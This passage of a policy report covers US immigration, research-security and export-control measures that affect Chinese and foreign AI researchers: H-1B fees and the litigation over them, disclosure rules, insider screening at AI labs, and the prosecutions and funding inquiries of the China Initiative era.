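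Two weeks later, after trade talks with China, Trump wrote that Chinese students could attend American universities, an arrangement that had "always been good with me." In August he said that the country would admit 600,000 of them. That would be more than twice the number then enrolled, but the White House said he meant two years' worth of visas under existing policy. He defended the idea again in November, arguing that many American colleges would fail without foreign students.

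As far as public figures show, the mass revocation that Rubio seemed to promise did not happen in the following months. The State Department said in August 2025 that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, and by January 2026 its total was about 8,000. These totals covered all nationalities, and the department did not say how many of the visas belonged to Chinese students. It attributed most of the first 6,000 revocations to overstays and crimes.

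But Rubio never formally withdrew the plan, and consular officers could refuse or revoke visas without it. A student deciding in 2025 whether to accept an American offer had to weigh the secretary of state's threat against the president's welcome, neither of which had legal force. The welcome also came out of trade negotiations, so she could reasonably wonder whether it would survive the next tariff dispute.

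### The $100,000 fee

On September 19, 2025, Trump signed Proclamation 10973, which required a $100,000 payment with new petitions for H-1B skilled-worker visas. Until then, a petition had usually cost employers a few thousand dollars in government fees. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) describes the proclamation as a first step to curb abuses and protect American workers. The proclamation (Federal Register, 2025) cites companies that hired foreign workers while laying off Americans, including a software company that won approval for more than 5,000 H-1B workers in a year when it announced over 15,000 layoffs.

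The fee applied to fewer cases than the first announcements suggested. Guidance collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project exempted employers from paying for someone already in the country who changed from another status to H-1B or extended an existing H-1B. Google could therefore have moved Chen from OPT to an H-1B without paying the $100,000 fee, but would have had to pay it if she had earned her doctorate in Zurich instead. The government could waive the fee in the national interest, but only in "extraordinarily rare" cases in which, among other conditions, no American was available for the job.

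By March 2026 the government had reported only 85 payments. Administration figures in Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) later showed more than 700 approved petitions. Part of the increase probably came from that spring's lottery, since employers file petitions for the winners from April. Seven hundred is less than 1% of the 85,000 places under the cap. These figures cover only employers who thought a hire was worth the price, not those who gave up or hired somebody already in the country.

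A frontier AI company that offers a senior researcher millions of dollars can easily absorb the $100,000 fee. Universities had more trouble because they are exempt from the H-1B cap but not from the fee, which was more than many postdocs earn in a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the main business lobby, complained that the fee put H-1B visas out of reach for many companies, especially smaller ones.

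The Chamber sued in Washington and lost. Miller Mayer's *District Court Rules Against Plaintiffs in $100,000 H-1B Fee Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Judge Beryl Howell's ruling of December 23, 2025, that Congress had given the president "broad authority to regulate entry into the United States." That authority comes from section 212(f) of the immigration act, which lets a president suspend the entry of any group of foreigners whose arrival he finds harmful to the country. Proclamation 10043 also relies on section 212(f).

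Twenty states led by California brought a separate case in Massachusetts, where Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the whole policy on June 8, 2026. According to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026), he found that the fee was a tax and that the power to restrict entry does not include a power to tax. He also found that the agencies had introduced the fee without following the required rulemaking procedure.

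The judges disagreed over whether a president who may bar a group entirely may also charge its members for admission. The objection to the fee is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a president who could charge any price for entry would have a source of money that Congress never approved. The Supreme Court's tariff decision in early 2026 strengthened this objection by holding that an executive power to regulate does not include a power to tax. The Chamber's lawyers argued that the same reasoning applies to the visa fee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* (2026).

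The government kept collecting the fee for several weeks after Sorokin's ruling, under a temporary order. On July 24 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused to suspend the ruling while it considers the government's appeal (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). The judges thought the government had not shown it was likely to win. The Chamber's appeal went to the D.C. Circuit. In March, two judges there seemed to doubt the government's claim that courts could not review the fee at all, according to Law360, a legal news service. A third case was pending in California that summer. If the appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may have to decide.

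On September 18, 2026, Trump extended the proclamation until September 21, 2027, although the government could not enforce it. The original was due to lapse after a year, so the extension would matter if a higher court overturned Sorokin's ruling. The same day, he ordered agencies to scrutinize H-1B employers that had laid off American workers, according to Law360's *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*.

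### The proposed $103,265 fee

DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published on August 25, proposes another fee of almost the same size. Employers would pay $103,265, on top of all existing fees, for every H-1B petition that counts toward the annual cap or uses one of the 20,000 advanced-degree places. The department says it wants to recover part of the cost of running the legal immigration system, including work by the Justice, State and Labor Departments. The fee would raise about $8.8 billion a year if employers filled all 85,000 places, though many would presumably drop out.

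This fee would affect Chen far more than the first one. It makes no exception for people already in the United States, so a company that hired her out of an American doctoral program would have to pay. Legal 500 notes that most universities would be exempt. If both fees were in force, a company that hired a researcher from abroad through the lottery would owe $203,265. Startups would have a strong reason to sponsor their best candidates for O-1A visas instead.

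This time DHS is relying on section 286(m) of the immigration act, which allows fees that recover the full cost of immigration services, and it is following the formal rulemaking process. Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026) examines whether that section authorizes such a fee. The law already lets DHS charge some applicants more so that it can serve others, such as asylum seekers, for free. Charging one small group for the work of four departments goes much further, and opponents will probably argue that this fee is also a tax. In mid-October 2026 the fee was still a proposal and the courts were still blocking the earlier one, according to an assessment reported by IANS.

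### Security measures and labor market measures

| Measure | Main aim | Who is affected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas Mantis checks | Security | Applicants in sensitive fields | In use |
| Proclamation 10043 | Security | Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain ties | In force, no end date |
| Plan to revoke Chinese students' visas | Security | Chinese students with party connections or in "critical fields" | Announced in May 2025, apparently little used |
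| $100,000 fee | Labor market | H-1B hires from abroad, of any nationality | Blocked since July 2026 |
| Lottery weighted by wage | Labor market | H-1B hires under the cap | In force since February 2026 |
| Higher minimum wages for H-1B workers | Labor market | H-1B hires | Proposed in March 2026 |
| $103,265 fee | Revenue | H-1B hires under the cap | Proposed in August 2026 |

The administration blurs this distinction by describing the $100,000 H-1B fee as a security measure. When Trump renewed the fee, he said that it would protect "the economic and national security interests of the United States" (quoted in Kulkarni, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*). The original proclamation also called abuse of the H-1B program a threat to national security, but on the grounds that cheap foreign labor discourages Americans from careers in science and technology, which has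 nothing to do with espionage. The fee would also be a poor security check, because an employer could bring in a worker by paying it. The security wording therefore doesn't make the fee a case of talent securitization, of which Proclamation 10043 is a clear example.

The labor market case for restriction is strongest against outsourcing companies. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to trade unions, argues that these companies won a large share of the visas in the old lottery and paid the lowest wages the law allowed. The administration says registrations by large outsourcing companies have since fallen by 92%, from 24,946 to 2,055. That is a real change in who uses the program, but the weighted lottery and the fee began within months of each other, and nobody has separated their effects.

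There is less evidence that American workers have benefited. Unemployment among recent college graduates fell from 5.8% in September 2025 to 5.7% in June 2026, according to Legal 500, and the share in jobs that do not require a degree rose slightly. These figures are weak evidence either way, because new H-1B workers are few compared with the roughly two million Americans who earn bachelor's degrees each year. Even a policy that helped some of those graduates would barely change national unemployment.

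Very little of this case applies to leading AI researchers, who are scarce and well paid, and seldom do work that an employer could give to a cheaper replacement. The weighted lottery accounts for this by giving them better odds. A flat fee penalizes a young researcher at a startup as much as a programmer doing routine work at an outsourcing firm, and the richest AI companies might simply pay it.

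Critics of Proclamation 10043 sometimes take the security case for it too lightly. Beihang and the other Seven Sons universities do a great deal of weapons research. The Georgetown center found in 2020 that, in a sample of 29 leading Chinese universities, these seven supplied about three-quarters of the graduates recruited by state defense companies. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence services. A consular officer usually has only a few minutes with each applicant and little chance of detecting someone who plans to take sensitive work home. An applicant with no such plan may still come under pressure years later. If individual checks cannot find the dangerous cases, a rule based on institutions is at least practical, and easier to apply consistently than an officer's hunch.

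One objection to the ban is that the university someone attended at 18 is weak evidence about what she will do at 25. Most Beihang graduates do not join the defense industry, and those who want to study abroad may be among the least likely to. The ban also leaves Chinese military researchers free to read American papers, use openly available models and recruit people from universities that are not on the list. Many of the students it keeps out will do their AI doctorates in China instead, some at the same defense-linked universities, and the United States will lose the chance to persuade them to stay after they graduate. Estimating how many researchers the restrictions have driven away requires evidence about applications, departures and careers.

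The government could narrow the ban but keep its principle by publishing the list, counting only recent or graduate-level ties, or letting applicants rebut the presumption by showing what they have worked on. Each change would admit some people the current rule excludes, but officials would have to judge more cases individually, using checks that are already slow. The risk-based vetting that Khawam and Schnabel propose would also need investigators who understand machine learning, and consulates have few.

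## How do employers, universities and funders screen researchers?

Universities and companies can observe a researcher for years, while a consular officer has only a few minutes with each visa applicant. They can also screen people who never needed a visa, including American citizens. Universities screen mostly because federal agencies make it a condition of research grants. Companies screen to comply with export law and to protect their secrets.

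### Disclosure of foreign posts and money

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, requires agencies that fund research to collect information about applicants' foreign ties. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the detailed rules in *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (2022).

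Applicants have to report more than salaries. *OSTP Foreign Interference and Research Security Guidance*, a summary by the consultancy Huron, lists applications to programs sponsored by foreign governments, gifts in kind, some sponsored travel, and visiting scholars and students whom the applicant's institution does not pay. A professor who hosts a student on a Chinese government scholarship therefore has to report him, even though she receives none of the money.

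Disclosure lets a funder see whether two sponsors are paying for the same work, or whether a professor has promised more time than she has, but it does not by itself forbid anything. Someone can still deceive the government by leaving things out, but an omission is often easier to prove than a leak, and prosecutors relied heavily on this under the China Initiative. According to COSSA's *OSTP Releases Guidance for NSPM-33, Long Awaited Research Security Roadmap*, the NSPM-33 guidance encourages researchers to correct earlier mistakes, which should help agencies distinguish forgetful researchers from dishonest ones.

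Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research security program that includes staff training and other safeguards. The government has been slow to finish the rules for these programs. In August 2025, COGR, an association of research universities, still listed the cybersecurity standards and the training on foreign travel as pending.

### "Malign" talent programs

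The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added a ban. An agency may not fund a proposal if one of the main researchers belongs to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program." U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* contains the definition, which has two parts. The first is that the researcher receives something of value, such as cash, research funding, travel or an honorary title, in exchange for at least one of the following:

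- passing on an American organization's nonpublic information without permission
- having to recruit other people to the program
- taking a foreign job, or founding a foreign laboratory or company, in breach of the grant's terms
- signing a contract that she can leave only in extraordinary circumstances
- accepting limits on her work under an American grant, or duplicating that work
- having to win grants from the sponsoring government for the foreign institution
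- having to leave her American employer or funder out of acknowledgments
- having to hide the arrangement from either of them
- having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks the grant's terms.

Under the second part, the sponsor must be a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other country the Secretary of State names), an organization based in one, or an institution or program on the lists the Pentagon keeps under section 1286 of the 2019 defense act.

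An American AI professor might accept a paid summer post at a Chinese university. The post is not a malign program if she reports it, her grant allows it and the contract contains none of the nine conditions. If the contract requires her to keep the post secret, it is a malign program and she cannot work on the grant. The same secret contract with a university in London would break the disclosure rules but would not normally count as a malign program, because Britain is not a country of concern. The definition can also cover a consulting contract with a private Chinese company that has no government involvement. Some ordinary academic activities are exempt. The University of Arkansas' *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* mentions sabbaticals, visiting scholarships and prizes such as the Nobel.

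This definition does not depend on a researcher's birthplace or citizenship. The act also requires agencies to apply its research security rules without discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin. But researchers who trained in China probably receive more offers from China than their colleagues do, so the rules affect them more.

### From individual reviews to lists

Some agencies also assess the security risk of individual proposals. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic computer science, introduced a review in 2024 that looked at researchers' current foreign posts, past failures to disclose and possible security uses of the work. Reviewers could discuss ways to reduce any risk before deciding whether to refuse funding.

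In July 2026 the NSF announced a simpler rule, under which it would no longer fund any collaboration with institutions on US restricted-party lists or with their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). Like Proclamation 10043, the rule judges people by their institution, so it excludes a pure mathematician at Beihang even if her work is harmless, but not a weapons researcher at an unlisted university.

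Congress has moved in the same direction through the annual defense acts. The act for fiscal year 2026 extended a limit on Pentagon research money for people who receive support from institutions on the section 1286 list, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU) summary *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. Negotiators left out a much broader House proposal, the SAFE Research Act, which would have applied to every federal research agency and penalized researchers for collaborations in the previous five years. University of Washington (2025) noted that "collaboration" could have included studying abroad and attending conferences. AAU objected that universities would have had to "terminate all engagements with numerous international universities and researchers."

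The House also wanted to stop lead researchers on certain defense projects from working for some foreign employers for three years afterwards. Universities called this unenforceable because they have no power over people who have left. The summary of the final act does not include the restriction. The argument is likely to continue. By mid-October 2026, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved separate versions of the next defense act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

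The Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. All 30 complied, taking more than 80 steps to end relationships. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) adds that some of these steps were precautionary and involved organizations not on the list. Officials praised seven universities for going beyond the minimum. The published totals do not show how many of the relationships had led to leaks, so they are better evidence of the Pentagon's influence over universities than of improved security.

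### Does Chen's employer need an export license?

Suppose Chen, the Chinese student, finishes her doctorate and takes a job at an American chip designer on an H-1B visa. Her manager wants to give her some confidential design files. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Showing her the files or explaining them aloud can be enough.

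Her employer has to work out four things:

1. **Do the regulations cover the files?** They exempt published information and most university research that is meant for publication, which is why Chen rarely met this problem as a student. They do cover confidential chip designs.
2. **Would sending the files to China require a license?** This depends on the exact technology. For a good deal of advanced chip technology it would, but several controls overlap and they treat employees differently. When the Commerce Department restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from that new requirement and left older controls in place.
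3. **Is Chen a foreign national for this purpose?** On an H-1B she is. With a green card she would not be. If she had become a Canadian citizen, the release would count as an export to Canada, because Commerce goes by a person's latest citizenship or permanent residence.
4. **Does an exception apply?** Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but Khawam and Schnabel point out that there is no comparable one for Chinese citizens.

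If Chen does need a license, the company applies for one specifically for her and includes her résumé. Officials check it for signs that she might pass the technology on, and they can attach conditions to an approval. Until they decide, the company must keep her away from the files, although she can do other work. The company cannot easily overlook the license requirement, because employers petitioning for an H-1B or O-1A must certify whether the job requires an export license.

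Military technology has separate rules, under which the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese citizens. Khawam and Schnabel note that this complicates AI work, because a lab testing whether a model can help design a weapon does not know in advance what the model will produce. They suggest excluding Chinese citizens from some weapons tests without barring them from the models in general.

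### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two whole AI models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off the models for every customer.

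Commerce had long sent private letters like this about particular buyers, but Just Security, a legal website, called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department withdrew the controls on June 30 after negotiations. During the two and a half weeks they were in force, Anthropic could not let some of the people who had helped build the models use them.

Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them have become citizens or permanent residents, so a ban would have affected a smaller share, but it would still have removed a large part of some teams.

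A presidential memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring says these could include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff. Such help could be very useful, because a company cannot search intelligence files to check whether an applicant's former employer is a front for a foreign spy agency.

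### Insiders at AI companies

Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing in November 2026 that people had sought jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected more to try. It also warned in its filing that foreign states or competitors could pressure staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Checks on new hires don't address this second risk, which is one reason companies also monitor existing staff.

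OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of their rules on access. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a system in which several people may have to approve access to sensitive material and permission can expire. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) required two people to authorize access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that this level of security did not cover sophisticated insiders.

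OpenAI has advertised for an investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a salary of up to $500,000, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business report. Candidates had to know software that collects security records from across a company and detects sensitive data leaving it or sudden changes in someone's behavior. Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data, counted 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic in 2026, up from nine in 2024, and 22 at OpenAI, as Jason Ma (2026) reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*.

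These efforts followed years of looser practice. Former OpenAI staff complained that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, in separate, tightly controlled places. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has yet tested the charges.

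Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments in late 2026 still placed OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. RAND designed level 3 to stop criminal gangs and insider threats, and levels 4 and 5 to stop governments.

### What discrimination law allows

An American company cannot simply stop hiring people from China. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. It protects Chen and an American citizen born in Shanghai equally.

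In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII lets an employer require American citizenship, unless the rule is a disguise for discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act restricts hiring by citizenship status, but it mainly protects citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum, so it doesn't help Chen while she is on an H-1B. She might have a claim under section 1981, a civil rights law from just after the Civil War, which federal courts in California read as protecting noncitizens.

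Title VII and the immigration act have exceptions for genuine legal and security requirements. The chip company can therefore ask about Chen's citizenship to find out whether it needs a license, and can keep the files from her until it has one. It cannot use export law as a general excuse for discrimination. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had demanded unnecessary documents from some noncitizens during export checks.

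Other laws limit how deeply a company can investigate someone. Huxiu reports that security experts recommend checks on finances and social contacts, and even lie detectors, which federal law bars most private employers from using. In California, where most frontier labs are based, an employer that hires a firm to investigate an applicant must tell her, get her permission and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that the disclosure rule can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Khawam and Schnabel would have Congress override it for a small set of sensitive jobs. Applicants for those jobs could then be unable to see and correct mistaken reports, and any test for a rare offense produces many mistakes.

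### Finding ten people among 10,000

Even a quite accurate check can flag mostly innocent people when very few researchers intend to steal secrets. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 researchers intend to, and that a check based on conduct, such as unexplained downloads or undisclosed foreign income, catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9 of the 10 and about 500 of the other 9,990, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be intending to steal secrets.

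Now suppose that 3,000 of the researchers are Chinese citizens and that 8 of the 10 thieves are among them. These invented figures favor screening by nationality, since they make a Chinese citizen about nine times as likely as anyone else to be a thief. The options then compare as follows:

| Method (hypothetical) | People flagged | Thieves caught | Share of flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
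| Flag every Chinese citizen | 3,000 | 8 | 0.3% |
| Check everyone's conduct | 509 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Check conduct of Chinese citizens only | 157 | 7.2 | 4.6% |
| Check everyone's conduct, then recheck those flagged | 33 | 8.1 | 24% |

Screening by nationality alone performs worst, although nationality carries some information in this example. Combining it with conduct reduces false alarms but misses nearly three in ten thieves, and a foreign service that noticed the pattern could recruit people of other nationalities. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, so a check aimed at China would not have flagged him. The last row generously assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's, but even a weaker second check would clear many innocent people. Conduct checks also fail in practice. For months, Google's systems did not detect Linwei Ding copying its files.

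Security officials reply that counting false alarms misses the point, because a single undetected insider can cost a great deal. The numbers partly support this. If each theft costs $1 billion and each investigation of an innocent researcher costs $50,000, the conduct check costs about $25 million in false alarms and prevents up to $9 billion in losses. It is worthwhile as long as a false alarm costs less than about 1/55 as much as a theft. Flagging every Chinese citizen is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than about 1/374 as much as a theft, and each false alarm costs more if it means losing the researcher.

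The result depends heavily on how many thieves there are. With one thief among the 10,000 instead of ten, the benefits of the conduct check fall by 90%, while the false alarms stay almost the same. Nobody knows the real number. "We cannot know what percentage of people are doing economic espionage," Matt Sheehan, of Sheehan and Zhuang, told Nikkei Asia in an article that KrASIA republished. He finds it hard to imagine that losses from espionage could match what Chinese researchers contribute to American AI. That is a reason not to exclude them as a group, but it does not count against a cheap check that lets nearly all of them keep working.

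A company can also restrict access to its most valuable files without trying to guess who is dishonest. If only 500 of the 10,000 researchers can open them, and the thieves are spread evenly, the average number of thieves with access falls from ten to 0.5. The limit still works if an honest employee later comes under pressure from a foreign government. Khawam and Schnabel would combine this with vetting, with basic checks for most staff and the most thorough checks for the few who could move model weights.

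However, limits on access slow honest people down, and AI companies want to move quickly. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." Limits also protect files better than they protect tacit knowledge, which people take with them when they leave.

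## What was the China Initiative and why did it end?

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department program to find and prosecute people who took American technology or secrets for China's benefit. It ran from November 2018 to February 2022. When a professor fails to disclose a position in China, a funder can refuse a grant and the university can dismiss the professor. Under the initiative, federal prosecutors treated some of these omissions as fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

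### What the department set out to do

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on November 1, 2018, during the trade war with China. He promised to stand up to "deliberate, systematic, and calculated threats" from the Chinese government, according to the USC US-China Institute's *Looking at the U.S. Justice Department's China Initiative* (2021). A Department of Justice fact sheet traces the program to a trade investigation that ended in March 2018 and found several Chinese practices unreasonable, including some investments abroad.

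Sessions announced a large corporate case on the initiative's first day. VOA reported that a grand jury in San Francisco had indicted Fujian Jinhua, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese government. Prosecutors accused it of conspiring with a Taiwanese company, UMC, to steal memory chip designs from the American firm Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

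Most of the program's goals concerned companies and infrastructure. Prosecutors were to speed up trade secret cases, look for threats in supply chains and help review Chinese investments. But another goal was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors," people who gather technology for a foreign government without being professional spies. The department cited laboratory and university researchers as examples, so professors were among the program's targets from the start.

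### Stealing secrets and hiding ties

Hongjin Tan's case is what most people would expect from such a program. Tan, a Chinese citizen, worked on batteries at Phillips 66, an American oil refiner. In December 2018 he resigned, saying he was going home to look after his parents. The company found that he had copied hundreds of files about a product worth more than $1 billion, and investigators found a job agreement with a Chinese company on his laptop. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and got two years in prison. According to a report described by Asia Times, Tan admitted to downloading one document by mistake and the Western media exaggerated the case, but this is hard to reconcile with his guilty plea.

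Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, had about $4.1 million in federal grants and hid that he was also in a Chinese talent program and receiving Chinese research money. Agents arrested him in Alaska in May 2020 as he prepared to fly to China with two laptops, three phones and several silver bars. He pleaded guilty to making false statements and was sentenced to 37 months in prison, longer than Tan's sentence.

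To convict Tan at trial, prosecutors would have had to prove that the files were valuable secrets and that he meant them to benefit someone other than their owner. Against Zheng, they needed a form, a Chinese contract and evidence that he had deliberately lied about something that mattered to the funder. They did not have to show that any secret had left the country, and much of the research in such cases was meant for publication anyway.

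That made concealment cases attractive to prosecutors, who soon brought many more of them. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that the program had "largely targeted academic researchers" since 2019. Its reporters classed cases involving undisclosed ties and similar offenses as research integrity cases. They found none among the 2018 cases, but 16 among the 31 new cases in 2020.

### How many people, and for what?

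The same reporters published the most thorough independent count in December 2021. They had built a database from court records and the department's own announcements:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases | 77 |
| Individuals charged | 148 |
| Individuals of Chinese heritage | 130 (88%) |
| Cases with a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft | 19 (25%) |
| Research integrity cases | 23 (30%) |
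| Defendants convicted | about 40 |
| Individuals still facing charges | 95 |

Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, as critics often point out, but that figure is somewhat misleading because most cases were still open. Of the 95 people still facing charges, 71 were abroad or had disappeared, as one would expect when prosecutors indict hackers in China. Among defendants whose cases had finished, roughly three-quarters had been convicted. That is still low for federal courts, where about nine in ten defendants plead guilty.

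The Department of Justice had never defined what made something a China Initiative case. On November 19, 2021, two days after the reporters sent questions about its public list, the department removed 39 defendants from it, including a professor whom a judge had just acquitted, and added a few others (Department of Justice, 2021). A spokesman said that staff had revised the page to reflect cases brought with the program's help. The deletions made the program's record look better than it was. They may help explain why the Republican congressman Lance Gooden later counted only "nearly 60" cases, in the Washington Examiner's *Why reintroducing the China Initiative is critical for American innovation*.

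The department preferred to cite other figures: about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade secret cases had some link to China. These percentages describe the cases prosecutors chose to bring, so if investigators look hardest at people with Chinese ties, the share of cases linked to China will rise even if the amount of theft stays the same.

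The 88% figure has a similar weakness as evidence of bias, because a program aimed at the Chinese government would mostly charge people with Chinese connections even if prosecutors were fair. Showing bias would require comparing people who did similar things. Andrew Chongseh Kim, a law professor, tried to do this with the Economic Espionage Act cases brought between 1996 and 2020. He found that the department issued press releases about 80% of defendants with Asian names and 51% of those with Western names. He also estimated that as many as one in three Asian American defendants may have been falsely accused. Lewis (2021), in *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’*, a commentary on Kim's data, stressed how much about the threat remains unknown. Court files, for instance, omit thefts that nobody detected and suspects whom prosecutors decided not to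 charge.

### Four professors

None of the four best-known academic defendants worked on AI, but AI professors apply for funding from many of the same agencies and disclose their foreign ties on the same kinds of forms.

Gang Chen, a Chinese-born American citizen, is a mechanical engineer at MIT. Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 with hiding Chinese positions from the Department of Energy when he applied for a grant, and with failing to report a Chinese bank account. They also said he had received about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT replied that the money was for a collaboration with the institute, not for Chen personally, and it paid for his defense. His colleagues were outraged almost immediately, which The Wire China contrasts with the reaction to other cases.

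Energy Department officials told prosecutors that the form had not required Chen to list the posts, and that they would have given him the grant anyway. This undermined the case because an omission counts as a crime only if it is "material," meaning it could have influenced the decision. Prosecutors dropped all charges in January 2022, saying they could no longer prove them.

**Anming Hu** is a Chinese-born Canadian citizen who researches nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. Federal law bars NASA from funding joint work with Chinese universities, and in February 2020 prosecutors accused Hu of hiding a post at the Beijing University of Technology to get NASA money. An FBI agent had followed him for almost two years, looking for evidence of espionage. At the trial in June 2021, the agent admitted passing on false information about Hu. The jury could not agree on a verdict.

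The judge acquitted Hu that September. He found no evidence that Hu had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for. Hu had spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job, though the university later took him back.

**Franklin Tao**, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was the first professor arrested under the program, in August 2019. A visiting scholar who had demanded $300,000 from him had reported him to the FBI. The evidence against Tao was stronger than that against Chen or Hu. He had negotiated a full-time position at Fuzhou University and told colleagues in Kansas that he was in Germany when he was in China. A jury convicted him on four counts in April 2022.

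The judge threw out three of Tao's four convictions that September, as The Scientist's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative* notes in an update. She held that Tao had deceived people but had not obtained any money by doing so, because he did the research that the grants paid for. In July 2024 an appeals court voted two to one to overturn the last conviction, for a false statement on a university form, because no agency was making a funding decision that the form could have affected.

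Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, has no Chinese ancestry. Wuhan University of Technology had agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month under China's Thousand Talents Plan and to give him $1.5 million for a laboratory. Lieber told Defense Department investigators that nobody had asked him to join the plan. He also left his Chinese income off his tax returns, and after his arrest he told the FBI he had brought some of it home in cash. A jury convicted him on all six counts in December 2021. The judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

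Prosecutors won their case against Lieber because he had lied directly to investigators and tax authorities, who clearly needed the truth. They lost the other three cases, which depended on grant or university forms, because they could not prove that the omissions were deliberate or had affected anyone's decision. None of the four defendants was charged with spying or stealing secrets.

Tao's conduct may still have been unacceptable despite the acquittals. A university has good reason to discipline a professor who misleads it about where he is working, but that is a matter for employers and funders, who can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs.

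### The health agency's inquiries

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, acted on weaker evidence and affected far more people than the prosecutors did. In August 2018, its director, Francis Collins, warned more than 10,000 institutions that foreign governments were trying to exploit American research. NIH staff then wrote to individual universities about named scientists who might have hidden foreign grants or jobs, or shared confidential grant applications. Each university had to investigate and report back.

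The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had raised concerns about 246 scientists. Of these, 103 (42%) had lost their jobs, and more than a fifth had been barred from NIH funding for up to four years. About 81% of the scientists were Asian, and 91% of the collaborations that raised concern were with China. Prosecutors had brought 23 research integrity cases by late 2021, so a scientist under suspicion was much more likely to lose a job after an NIH letter than to stand trial.

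These scientists had fewer protections than a defendant in court. No judge examined the evidence, and many left under pressure without a public finding. The universities also had a conflict of interest, since a medical school that defended its professor too firmly could put its other grants at risk.

According to *Science*, the universities found no support for the agency's suspicions in only 14 of the 246 cases. Asia Times gives the same totals of 103 and 246, but they come from a report that is too generous to the scientists in blaming minor infractions and misunderstandings. Some scientists had concealed whole laboratories in China, while others had omitted unpaid titles that they once had no reason to think mattered to anyone. The totals don't separate these cases.

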